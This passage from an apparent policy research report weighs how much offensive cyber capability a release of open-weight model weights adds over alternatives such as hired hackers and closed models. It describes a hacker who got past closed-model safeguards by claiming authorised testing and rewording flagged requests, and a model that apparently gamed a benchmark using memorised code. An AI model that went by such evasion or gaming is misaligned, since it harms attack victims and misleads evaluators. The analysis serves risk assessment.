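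The report calls the contest a "controlled comparison", although teams weren't randomly assigned to use agents. Hack The Box also sells cybersecurity training, including for AI agents, and the report advises companies to spend more on such training. This commercial interest is a reason to want the data for each team, though it doesn't make the figures wrong. The report doesn't name the models the teams used, so readers can't tell whether open-weight models contributed to the advantage.

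Professionals in a new study would probably use AI at work too, so the experimenter has to decide whether the hired attacker may use it. If the tested model is open-weight, a realistic contractor would keep any other models he already uses and lose only the tested one.

### Time estimates as a substitute for a human arm

Professionals are expensive to recruit, so some studies instead ask experts to estimate how long a person would take. Rodriguez and colleagues did this for the 13 famous attacks they studied, and AISI's figure of 20 hours for one of its cyber ranges is the same kind of estimate.

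When researchers convert expert time into money, the choice of wage can matter as much as the time estimate. Rodriguez and colleagues used a $500,000 salary, four times the figure in the ARTEMIS study, so the same day of work would cost four times as much.

An expert who already knows the solution may also forget to allow for dead ends, and people making estimates usually assume success. In the ARTEMIS study, most vulnerabilities turned up in only one or two people's reports. If someone asks how long a professional would take to find one of those, the best answer may be that most wouldn't find it in ten hours.

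Measured times can also mislead. Cybench, a collection of CTF challenges for testing AI agents, uses the first-solve time, which is the fastest team's time in the original contest. This can be far below the typical time. If solving times are independent and follow an exponential distribution with an average of μ, the average for the fastest of n teams is μ/n. With 100 teams and an average of 10 hours, we would expect the fastest team to finish in about six minutes, so a model that takes an hour would be much slower than that team but faster than most of the others. Real solving times won't follow this formula exactly.

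Studies should not mix estimated and measured times in one average or trend. Suppose experts estimate k times the true human time. The model's apparent speed advantage is then

k × t(human) / t(model)

If a model is always three times as fast as a professional, but experts estimate that the professional would take twice as long as they really do, the model will appear three times as fast on measured tasks and six times as fast on estimated ones. Researchers are more likely to measure short tasks and estimate long ones, because long tasks cost more to measure. A graph combining both kinds of task would then show the model's advantage growing with task length, even though the advantage is constant.

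To check for this, researchers can pay professionals to attempt a random sample of the tasks that the experts estimated. Comparing the professionals' times with the experts' estimates gives a rough value for k. Here too, researchers should keep the people who fail in the results and record their time as "more than" the limit.

### What criminals charge

A penetration tester's salary is pay for legal work. Most people who earn it would refuse to break into a stranger's email account, and those who agreed would want more money for the risk of prison. Criminal sellers also tend to charge for results instead of hours.

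The best evidence on retail prices comes from *Hack for Hire* (2019), by Mirian, DeBlasio and colleagues. They posed as buyers and, with Google's permission, asked 27 services to hack the Gmail accounts of invented victims. When a service succeeded, they paid between $100 and $460. Services that attacked and failed did not ask for payment.

The advertised prices were often misleading. One service advertised $123 but eventually charged $383, partly because the victims' accounts used two-factor authentication (here, a code sent by text message). Another service raised its advertised price for a Gmail account from $123 in 2017 to $384 in October 2018. A price from an old advertisement could make hiring look much cheaper than it is.

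States appear to pay far more. The US Justice Department (2025) charged employees of the Chinese company i-Soon with hacking for China's security ministries, and alleged that the company billed the ministries about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox. According to the indictment, i-Soon charged extra to analyze the stolen data. No court had tested these allegations when the department announced them.

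| What the buyer gets | Price | How the seller charges |
|---|---|---|
| A US penetration tester's time | About $60 an hour in salary | By time, whether or not the test finds anything |
| A break-in to an ordinary Gmail account, 2019 study | $100 to $460 | Mostly on success |
| An email inbox for a Chinese ministry (alleged) | $10,000 to $75,000 | For each inbox hacked |
| Access to an already infected device | Median asking price of $5 | For each device |
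| Access to an already compromised online account | Median asking price of $7 | For each account |

The last two prices come from *Malware Finances and Operations* (2023), a study of online criminal markets. They are low because the seller has already broken in, often without a particular buyer in mind. They are therefore a suitable baseline for an attacker who will take any victim, but not for one who wants a particular person's email.

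Some hired attackers need no payment in advance. The Justice Department's *Russian Citizen Sentenced to Prison for Hacking into U.S. Companies* (2026) describes Aleksei Volkov, who broke into company networks and supplied the access to ransomware groups. When a victim paid, he received a share of the ransom. A group with little cash can therefore work with a skilled attacker if he trusts it to pay him afterwards. An experimenter who counts only upfront spending would miss this cost, because the group pays it out of the ransom.

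The task also has to match the service. Four of the five services that attacked Mirian and colleagues' invented victims used phishing (deceptive messages meant to obtain passwords or codes), and the fifth sent malware. None attacked the websites the researchers had set up as another way in. The services' prices are therefore a reasonable baseline for a model that writes phishing messages, but nearly irrelevant to one that writes exploits for Firefox.

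### Trust, fraud and the risk of arrest

Besides paying, a buyer has to find a service that will carry out the attack. Of the 27 services Mirian and colleagues contacted, ten never replied, nine refused the job, and eight accepted it. Five of those eight attacked, and three appeared to be frauds. One of the apparent frauds asked for money in advance, then for more to get past two-factor authentication, and never tried to log in to the victim's account.

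A buyer in that market had to contact more than five services, on average, to find one that would attempt an attack. An inexperienced buyer may also be unable to tell a fraud from a genuine attacker who needs more time, since the real attacks took up to 25 days. The market was also small. Google traced 372 targeted accounts to three of the services over seven months, which suggests that these services could not have replaced an automated system aimed at thousands of people.

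Larger buyers may use an intermediary. Aviram Azari, for example, ran hacking projects for clients and paid groups in India and elsewhere to do the phishing, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Israeli Hacker-For-Hire Sentenced To 80 Months In Prison*, 2023). The clients paid him more than $4.8 million over nearly five years. An intermediary saves the client the trouble of finding reliable hackers, but he adds his own fee and is one more person who knows about the crime.

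Police also try to make buyers distrust sellers. In *NCA infiltrates cyber crime market with disguised DDoS sites* (2023), the UK's National Crime Agency revealed that it was running fake websites offering DDoS attacks, which overwhelm a website with traffic. Several thousand people had accessed the sites, and investigators collected the details of those who registered. In April 2026, police in 21 countries sent more than 75,000 warnings to suspected customers of such services and made four arrests, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust*.

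Few of the suspected customers in that operation can have been arrested, but a DDoS attack is a cheap, automated service, and the police may treat someone who commissions a break-in more severely. Azari and Volkov, who were sellers, received sentences of 80 and 81 months, and the risk of such sentences probably raises the prices sellers charge. Nobody can estimate a buyer's chance of going to prison from convictions alone, because the figures omit buyers whom the police never identify.

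Using any model removes the need to trust another criminal, and an attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own machine also avoids the developer's monitoring. He can still leave traces on the victim's network, so the model removes only the risk that comes from hiring. Researchers can account for this benefit by asking participants what price difference would make them indifferent between using a model and hiring an attacker, though people in a laboratory may answer differently from criminals who risk prison.

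## Comparing with closed models and earlier open models

An attacker who can't or won't hire anyone can use a different AI model. When deciding whether to release a model's weights, the comparison with other models usually matters most, since many attackers already use them.

Researchers can run this comparison without recruiting participants, since an agent can attempt the same task as often as the budget allows. Most published comparisons work this way, so their figures measure what each model does when researchers run it. These figures are a reliable measure of uplift only if attackers would get about as much out of each model as the researchers did.

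### Three kinds of closed-model access

A control arm with "a closed model" can mean the public service, the access that a determined misuser can sustain, or a helpful-only version.

The public service is what a new customer gets, with its refusals, filters and monitoring in place. If participants give up when the model refuses, the experiment measures what an easily discouraged attacker could do.

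A determined misuser gets more than that by rewording refused requests, splitting a job into parts that look harmless, claiming to have permission, and opening another account after losing the first.

A helpful-only version of a closed model never refuses requests. Ordinary attackers can't obtain one, but its score gives a rough upper limit on what they could get from the closed model by evading its safeguards.

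Suppose an attacker succeeds in 50% of attempts with a new open-weight model. (All the figures in this table are invented.)

| Closed-model baseline | Success rate under the baseline | Uplift from the open model |
|---|---|---|
| Public service, stopping at the first refusal | 20% | +30 points |
| Access a determined misuser can sustain | 40% | +10 points |
| Helpful-only version | 55% | −5 points |

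For an attacker who would otherwise use the closed model, sustained access is the best feasible alternative, so the open model's true uplift is 10 points. Using the public service as the baseline overstates that uplift by 20 points, while using the helpful-only version understates it by 15. A developer can therefore truthfully report that its open model scores below a helpful-only closed model, even though the release makes this attacker more successful.

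The harder the safeguards are to get around, the more sustained access offers beyond the public service. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The research group OALABS obtained a copy of his working directory. His prompts were often vague and showed little skill, and he told the models that he was doing an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. He reworded the flagged requests less aggressively, and this worked every time.

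An experimenter can express such obstacles as a cost. If a session costs c, the chance of losing the account in a session is f, and a replacement account costs R, then the average cost per session is

c + f × R

Ten flags in more than 1,000 sessions is a rate below 1%. Even if every flag had cost the hacker an account worth $50 (an invented price), the safeguards would have added less than 50 cents to the average cost of a session. For this attacker, the helpful-only version would have been a fairly accurate baseline.

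The case came to light because the hacker was successful and careless, so it can't show how many others gave up. Safeguards also differ between models. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tried simple techniques for getting past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. The techniques worked between 64% and 100% of the time, but did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so an independent replication would be useful. If the result holds, sustained access to current Claude models may be much less useful to an attacker than it was to the hacker in Uren's case, at least if the attacker knows only simple techniques.

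Some closed models are not available to the public. Baptista and Chen reported that Anthropic offers Mythos 5, a version of its Fable 5 model without the cybersecurity safeguards, only to vetted organisations. An attacker would have to get through the vetting by deception or take over an approved customer's account. Most attackers therefore have almost no sustained access to Mythos 5, and using it as the baseline would hide nearly all of the uplift from an open model of similar ability.

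### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss along with *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, which tried to measure how dangerous the model could become if an attacker trained it further. The researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who couldn't build such a model from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing requests and gave another extra training on hacking exercises.

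In biology, the study compared the adapted model with a helpful-only version of OpenAI's closed model o3 and with the three open-weight models mentioned earlier. In cybersecurity, it used only the production version of o3 as a baseline. OpenAI considered a helpful-only version unnecessary there because production o3 refused only 0.7% of the time on these tests.

The researchers trained the cyber version on 264 CTF challenges, most of them at high-school or university level, and held back a set of professional challenges for the final test. They also tested it on five small cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty. To stop the model from looking up solutions, they blocked websites with write-ups of the challenges.

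On the professional challenges, the extra training seemed to raise the success rate slightly, but the change was within the confidence intervals. OpenAI calls these 95% intervals, although a footnote gives their range as the 5th to the 95th percentile, which would make them 90% intervals. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3 on the CTFs. On the cyber ranges, every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints.

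Other methods of improving the model's performance, such as letting it choose between several next steps, added no more than four percentage points. Web access didn't help much either. The adapted model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing found something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up on a promising approach too early. The original gpt-oss never refused a cyber task in these tests, so removing refusals could not improve its results.

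OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. The estimate comes from the formula

share solved after k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance of success on one try and α measures how much repeated tries help. If α is 1, every try is independent. A model with a 20% chance per try would then reach 75% after seven tries. If α is 0.3, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes, the same model would need about 440. (These values of p and α are invented.) An attacker searching downloaded source code for flaws could afford hundreds of tries. Someone attacking a live network would probably set off alarms long before then.

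The results show that in August 2025, gpt-oss was no better at these tasks than o3, a closed model that anyone could pay to use. OpenAI tested the production version of o3, but this made little difference because it hardly ever refused. However, OpenAI ran the tests internally, with no risk of a ban, so the results don't account for the monitoring that someone misusing o3 would face.

The study also never tested DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking on the cyber tasks, so it can't show whether gpt-oss added anything to the open models already available. That comparison matters most to an attacker who avoids closed models. The study's reported score of zero on the ranges is also out of date as a guide to open-weight models.

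### When only the new model is adapted

In the biology comparison, OpenAI adapted its own model but left the three rival open models as their developers had released them. Write Y′ for a model's success rate after adaptation. The study measured Y′(new) − Y(old), while the uplift for an attacker who can adapt either model is Y′(new) − Y′(old). The error is the difference between the two:

Y′(old) − Y(old)

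Comparing an adapted new model with an unadapted old one overstates the uplift by the amount the old model would have gained from the same adaptation. Suppose, using invented figures, that adaptation raises a new model's score from 25% to 30% and an old model's from 22% to 28%. This comparison gives an uplift of 8 percentage points, although the adapted new model scores only 2 points higher than the adapted old one.

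OpenAI acknowledged that it was underestimating the worst that its rivals' models could do. It argued that this bias made its conclusion safer, because a rival model that beat the adapted gpt-oss without similar extra training really was more capable. This argument is reasonable when a developer is trying to show that a release adds little. But a critic who used the same comparison to show that gpt-oss had added a lot would be counting some of the benefit of the extra training as an effect of the release.

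The opposite mistake would be more dangerous. If a developer tests its new model with refusals intact but compares it with older models whose refusals users have already removed, the new model will look weaker than it will be a few weeks after release, once users have removed its refusals too.

Adapting every competing model is expensive, and OpenAI said it didn't have the capacity. But the baseline only needs to be the best feasible alternative, so an experimenter can adapt just the two or three strongest earlier open models. Adapting only the strongest one is risky because training may change the ranking.

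### The UK institute's estimate of the gap

In July 2026, AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capability. It matched each leading open model with a closed model that performed about equally well and counted the months between their release dates. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by 4 to 7 months. In internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

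Part of the evidence comes from 70 narrow tasks covering skills such as finding vulnerabilities, web exploitation and cryptography. AISI classes 18 of them as suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier, and AISI found that this held at all four difficulty levels, though the expert level had only eight tasks. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

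The longer test was a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines, which a model has to attack in 32 steps. Each model had ten runs. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a frontier model even at release. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, at the top of AISI's chart, nearly completed the attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

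The models differed more in price than in ability. A full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. For an attacker who needs only that level of skill, V4-Pro therefore greatly lowers the cost per success without changing the success rate. The saving may not extend to harder tasks, where V4-Pro might need many more attempts. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, although AISI ran the open models through other providers.

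AISI considers the range results weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because it has only a few ranges. It can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. The ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

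The evidence that the gap is now months long is stronger than the evidence that it has narrowed. The two ranges overlap at 6 to 7 months, and the 2026 figure depends on two models that AISI picked because they were candidates for the leading open model. AISI also cautions that the result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

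Newer open models appeared within weeks, including Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI on 16 July 2026. AISI tested it with CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and they published their assessment before the weights were available (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Moonshot has since released the weights, according to TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack*.

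On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps is more informative.

The assessment also used ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Models get credit for each stage they complete toward a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Its 8-point lead over GLM-5.2 would therefore not have helped an attacker who needs a finished exploit.

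These closed models ran with their system-level safeguards disabled, although UK AISI / CAISI note that the public versions have them switched on. The comparison is therefore close to the helpful-only baseline. Kimi K3 attempted every attack despite its safeguards. For an attacker limited to public versions, Kimi K3 may be much closer to the best alternative than the gap between 17 and 28.5 steps suggests.

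Access to Kimi K3 is also limited. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, far more than an ordinary computer can hold. Irregular ran its own copy, but most attackers would have to rent hardware or use a hosting company.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's test on ExploitBench, the model built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview's lead would run from about −3 to 6 percentage points. The real interval is wider because each model attempted each of the 41 flaws about ten times, and attempts on the same flaw aren't independent.

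Anthropic also tested the models on 100 tasks from an internal benchmark. GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in four of them, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did so in none. If the two GLM models were equally good and exactly one of them solved each of those four tasks, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that GLM-5.3 solved all four. The result is therefore only suggestive evidence of progress between the two open releases.

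In Z.ai's own figures, the gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 depends heavily on the test. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, they scored 54.4% and 78.0%. Nobody had independently verified these results when Baptista and Chen reported them. The scores suggest that using GLM-5.3 instead of Mythos 5 would matter little to an attacker who needs help finding flaws, but a lot to one who needs finished exploits.

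Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on simulated attacks with several dependent stages. The model never refused, and it completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* compares this with GPT-6 Astra's 9 of 10, but the two tests weren't identical, so the difference between 23% and 90% doesn't measure the gap between the models.

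Memorised code can also distort such comparisons. In a separate test, Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reported that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. The model could identify what had changed by comparing the altered code with the original it had memorised. Irregular had noticed the same behaviour in closed models. If an open and a closed model have memorised different code, part of the performance gap between them comes from their training data and would disappear on a target that neither was trained on.

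Open models came even closer to closed ones in two commercial tests from November 2026. The company Vals built two simulated company networks and compared a DeepSeek model with GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers through a restricted programme. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which relays a report in *WIRED*, DeepSeek achieved 73% of objectives overall and the OpenAI model 81%. One attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model, so an attacker could run DeepSeek at least five times for the price of one OpenAI attempt.

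The other test used newly built web applications that no model could have seen in training. The security company A Security ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 and five closed models inside its own attack system, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. DeepSeek found 93% of the planted flaws and the best closed model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, found 86%, a difference of about one flaw per application, since each contained 14. DeepSeek cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw and the closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85, though these figures leave out part of the system's running costs. The closed models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, so the test doesn't show how the open models would have compared with Anthropic's.

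| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model | Access to the closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI / CAISI, average step reached out of 32 | Kimi K3, 17 | Top US models, 28.5 | Safeguards disabled for the test |
| UK AISI / CAISI, flaws on which the model ran its own code | Kimi K3, 0 of 41 | Top US models, 20 of 41 on average | Safeguards disabled for the test |
| Anthropic, complete exploits, in Kumari | GLM-5.3, 50 of 410 | Mythos Preview, 56 of 410 | Limited release to trusted defenders |
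| Vals, objectives in the harder network, in Mediafax | DeepSeek, 21 of 31 | GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, 27 of 31 | Restricted programme |
| A Security, planted flaws found, in Infosecurity Magazine | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 93% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 86% | Commercial model |

In the first four rows, the researchers tested the closed model in a form that most attackers could not use. Those rows show how close open models are to the frontier, but not how much an attacker gains by using the open model instead of the closed models he can access.

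### Why a lag in months is not uplift

Estimates of the lag differ even for a single model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, of which CAISI is part, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading US systems, according to The Straits Times. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used an index from the research organisation Epoch AI to get the longer estimate in the title. The estimates may differ because they use different tests and combine them in different ways.

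A lag helps defenders plan when to patch, because it shows roughly when a capability once confined to closed models becomes available without a developer's controls. AISI treats it as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get something similar. Anthropic used the limited release of Mythos Preview this way, and Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software with it. GLM-5.3 came out about four months after Mythos Preview.

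It is much less useful for estimating how many attacks a release will add. For one thing, a lag in months doesn't translate into a fixed difference in success rates. If closed models improve by g percentage points a month and open models trail by L months, the difference is

g × L

Open models can fall further behind closed models in capability even as the time lag between them shrinks. Suppose closed models improve by 2 points a month and open models lag by 8 months, which puts open models 16 points behind. If progress speeds up to 6 points a month and the lag falls to 5 months, the gap nearly doubles to 30 points.

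The lag also doesn't account for who can use the closed model. GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview performed about equally on ExploitBench, so GLM-5.3's measured uplift over Mythos Preview is close to zero. But hardly any attackers had access to Mythos Preview. Their alternatives were public closed models with safeguards, or earlier open models such as Kimi K3, and GLM-5.3 may have given them substantial uplift over those.

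The time until another open model would have offered the same capability is more relevant for judging a single release. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, and Kimi K3 overtook it in July on UK AISI / CAISI tests. If Z.ai had never released GLM-5.2, attackers willing to use Kimi K3 would have waited only a month or two for something better. Those who needed a smaller or cheaper model might have waited longer. Neither wait depends on GLM-5.2 being 4 to 7 months behind closed models.

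Uren thinks the shrinking gap means that the hacker who broke into 14 companies could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open model that runs locally, and that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". His view is plausible for routine break-ins, although nobody has repeated the hacker's attacks with Qwen 3.6. If Uren is right, a new open model adds little to the success rate of routine attacks, because an older open model is already good enough. Older models are a weaker alternative for harder work, since Kimi K3 produced no complete exploits on ExploitBench and GLM-5.3 produced 50 a few weeks later.

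### Rolling and fixed baselines

When the baseline is the best open model already released, every release changes the baseline for the next one. Suppose novices succeed in 10% of attempts with the best open model today, and ten further releases each add 2 percentage points. A developer's rule that allows the release of any model adding less than 5 points to the baseline would allow all ten, even though together they raise the novices' success rate to 30%.

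In symbols, Y₀ is the success rate at the start and Yᵢ the rate after release i. The individual increases add up to the total:

(Y₁ − Y₀) + (Y₂ − Y₁) + … + (Y₁₀ − Y₉) = Y₁₀ − Y₀ = 20 points

If each release adds 2 points of uplift over the one before it, a rolling baseline, which compares each release with its predecessor, gives 2 points every time. A fixed baseline, which compares every release with the same starting point, gives 2 points for the first release, 4 for the second and 20 for the tenth.

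In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI judged the marginal risk of gpt-oss to be small, but warned that a series of open releases could raise capabilities to high or critical levels without any single clear jump. It therefore advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

The argument for a rolling baseline is that it measures the effect of releasing one particular model. If the developer of the tenth model withholds it, attackers can still use the ninth and succeed in 28% of attempts. Withholding the tenth model therefore lowers their success rate by 2 percentage points, but it also deprives defenders and everyone else of any benefits the model would have brought. A fixed baseline would attribute 20 points to the tenth developer, including 18 that were beyond its control.

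But every developer in the series can use the same reasoning, so nobody is ever responsible for the total uplift. The result is even stranger when two developers release equally capable models in the same week. Each can correctly say that attackers would have had the other's model anyway, so each release adds nothing relative to the other, even if both models are 10 points better than anything before them.

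Small improvements between models are also harder to measure. By the usual approximation, a trial needs about 3,800 attempts in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 10% to 12%, but only about 60 to detect an increase from 10% to 30%. A developer that runs a few hundred attempts will usually find no significant difference between a model and its predecessor when the improvement is small, and the success rate could triple over ten such comparisons without a significant difference in any of them.

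A fixed baseline also has problems. Researchers have to choose its starting date, and an earlier date will usually give a larger total. The total may also include increases that the open releases didn't cause. Suppose that without any of the ten releases, attackers would have turned to closed models and succeeded in 24% of attempts by the end. The ten releases together would then have caused only 6 points of the 20-point rise in the success rate.

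The two baselines therefore suit different decisions. A developer deciding whether to release one model needs the rolling figure, because it measures the effect of releasing that model. A government deciding how much to spend on defence needs the fixed figure, because hospitals and companies will face attackers who have the full 30%. To decide whether to restrict open releases in general, the government needs the 6-point figure, and calculating it from either baseline requires an estimate of what attackers would have done with closed models alone.

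Irregular's tests on its suite of multi-stage attacks give a small real example. GLM-5.2 solved none of the scenarios, Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model with a verified solve, and GLM-5.3 then completed three. Each release looks like a modest step against a rolling baseline, but compared with GLM-5.2, open-weight models went from completing no attacks to completing three within about two months.

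An open-weight model makes a better fixed baseline than a closed one because researchers can keep a copy and run it again years later on new tasks. The tasks have to cover a wide range of difficulty. Otherwise, the old model will fail all of them while the new one solves them all, and the measured change will depend more on the choice of tasks than on the models.

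## Calculating the marginal risk of one release against each baseline

Suppose a developer is about to release the weights of a new model. Researchers have measured how often attackers break into a set of test machines with the new model and with each alternative. The figures in this example are invented. For simplicity, every attacker has the same success rate with a given option.

| Baseline | Success rate under the baseline | Success rate with the new open model | Difference |
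|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 20% | 40% | +20 points |
| Web search plus existing tools | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| Closed model | 45% | 40% | −5 points |
| Earlier open model | 38% | 40% | +2 points |
| Hired skilled attacker | 70% | 40% | −30 points |

A critic of the release could quote the +20 and the developer could quote the −5, and both would be accurate. To calculate marginal risk from these differences, the researchers also need to know how reliably attackers can get each alternative, what it costs, and how many would use it.

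Tse and colleagues recommend stricter safety work the more capable an open model is relative to the best closed models, with the most intensive testing for releases that exceed them. If the closed model in the table is the best available, the new model falls 5 points short and would not get the most intensive testing. But the comparison is reassuring only if attackers can use the closed model.

### Adjusting for access

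The closed model's 45% applies only while the attacker has access to it. If he has access for a share a of his attempts and uses something else for the rest, his success rate under this baseline is

a × Y(closed) + (1 − a) × Y(fallback)

Suppose the attacker keeps access to the closed model through 60% of attempts and otherwise falls back on web search plus existing tools. The baseline becomes 0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 30 = 39%, so the new model adds 1 percentage point. If access lasts through only 20% of attempts, the baseline is 33% and the new model adds 7 points. The two models are equally useful when access lasts through two-thirds of attempts.

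Better safeguards on closed models increase the marginal risk of an open release. When a developer's enforcement cuts access to its closed model from 60% to 20%, the success rate of attackers without the new model falls from 39% to 33%. Attackers who can download the new model still succeed 40% of the time, so the marginal risk of the release rises from 1 to 7 percentage points, and the release cancels the benefit of the stricter enforcement.

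The marginal risk also depends on the attacker's fallback. An attacker who turns to the earlier open model when he loses access would succeed in 0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 38 = 42.2% of attempts, more than with the new model alone. The release would help him only if he made the new model his fallback, which would raise his success rate to 43%.

The formula assumes that an attacker who loses access to the closed model loses nothing else. In practice, he may have spent hours on an attack before the model refuses a crucial step, leaving him less time to use the tools. His success rate after a refusal could then be well below 30%.

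Researchers could estimate *a* from how long attackers are willing to spend on an attack. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes an "uplift model" that combines the time people need to get around a model's safeguards with the time novices are willing to spend. Suppose an attack takes 10 hours with an unrestricted closed model and 30 hours with its safeguards on. If 60% of the attackers who would spend 10 hours would also spend 30, then *a* is 60%. The attackers who persist still spend the extra 20 hours, so the effort per success should include that time.

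Open models don't need this adjustment for bans and refusals. But some attackers will lack the hardware to run a large open model, and researchers should adjust for that in the same way.

Releasing an open model can also improve attackers' access to closed models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, because monitoring makes those weaknesses harder to find on the closed models directly. If this raised access from 60% to 70%, an attacker who stayed with the closed model would succeed in 40.5% of attempts instead of 39%. A test that compared only the two models' success rates would miss this effect.

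### Cost per success

An attempt with the new open model costs $10 and succeeds 40% of the time, so each success costs $10 / 0.40 = $25. The hired attacker charges $2,000 per attempt and succeeds 70% of the time, so each success costs about $2,857. The new model's success rate is 30 percentage points lower, but its cost per success is less than a hundredth of the hired attacker's.

Most of that saving was available before the release. If the earlier open model also costs $10 an attempt, each success with it costs about $26, so the new model saves only about a dollar per success.

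The $10 has to be the average over all attempts, because failures can cost more than successes. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026), which tested coding agents on penetration-testing tasks, found that successful scans by OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 cost an average of $0.15 and failed ones $0.505. The agent spent much of its budget on targets where it never found a way in. The average over all scans was $0.266, which implies that about 67% succeeded and that each success cost about $0.40 with failures included. Averaging only the successful scans would understate that cost by more than half.

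Like ARTEMIS's hourly prices, the dollar totals in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) exclude human time. They also exclude servers and storage. If our attacker spends an hour on each attempt and values his time at $30 an hour, the new model costs $40 per attempt and $100 per success. *Beyond Success Rate* stops any run that exceeds its budget and counts it as a failure. Raising the limit would let some of those runs succeed but would also increase spending, so studies with different limits could report different costs for the same agent.

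*DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) provides figures for a real comparison between a system of agents running on open-weight models and GPT-5.5, a closed model. The researchers tested the system on 869 cases from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must turn a known flaw into a working attack. With GLM-5.3, the system exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases at an average of $20.91 per case, or about $116 per successful exploit. GPT-5.5 did so in 129 cases at $35.43 per case, or about $239 per successful exploit. GPT-5.5 apparently did not run inside the same system, so the system's design may account for part of the difference.

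The earlier open model GLM-5.2 produced 18.94 exploits per $1,000 in the same system, or about $53 each. GLM-5.3 therefore costs about half as much per exploit as GPT-5.5, but more than twice as much as GLM-5.2. An attacker who will take any exploit gets more of them per dollar from GLM-5.2, but that model may be unable to exploit a particular flaw, however much the attacker spends.

### Weighting by attacker

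Suppose 1,000 attackers each make one attempt. Without the new model, 700 would use web search plus existing tools, 250 would use the closed model with 60% access, and 50 would hire someone. After the release, everyone in the first two groups switches to the new model, while the other 50 still hire someone.

| Option without the release | Attackers | Success rate before | Success rate after | Extra successes |
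|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search plus existing tools | 700 | 30% | 40% | 70 |
| Closed model with 60% access | 250 | 39% | 40% | 2.5 |
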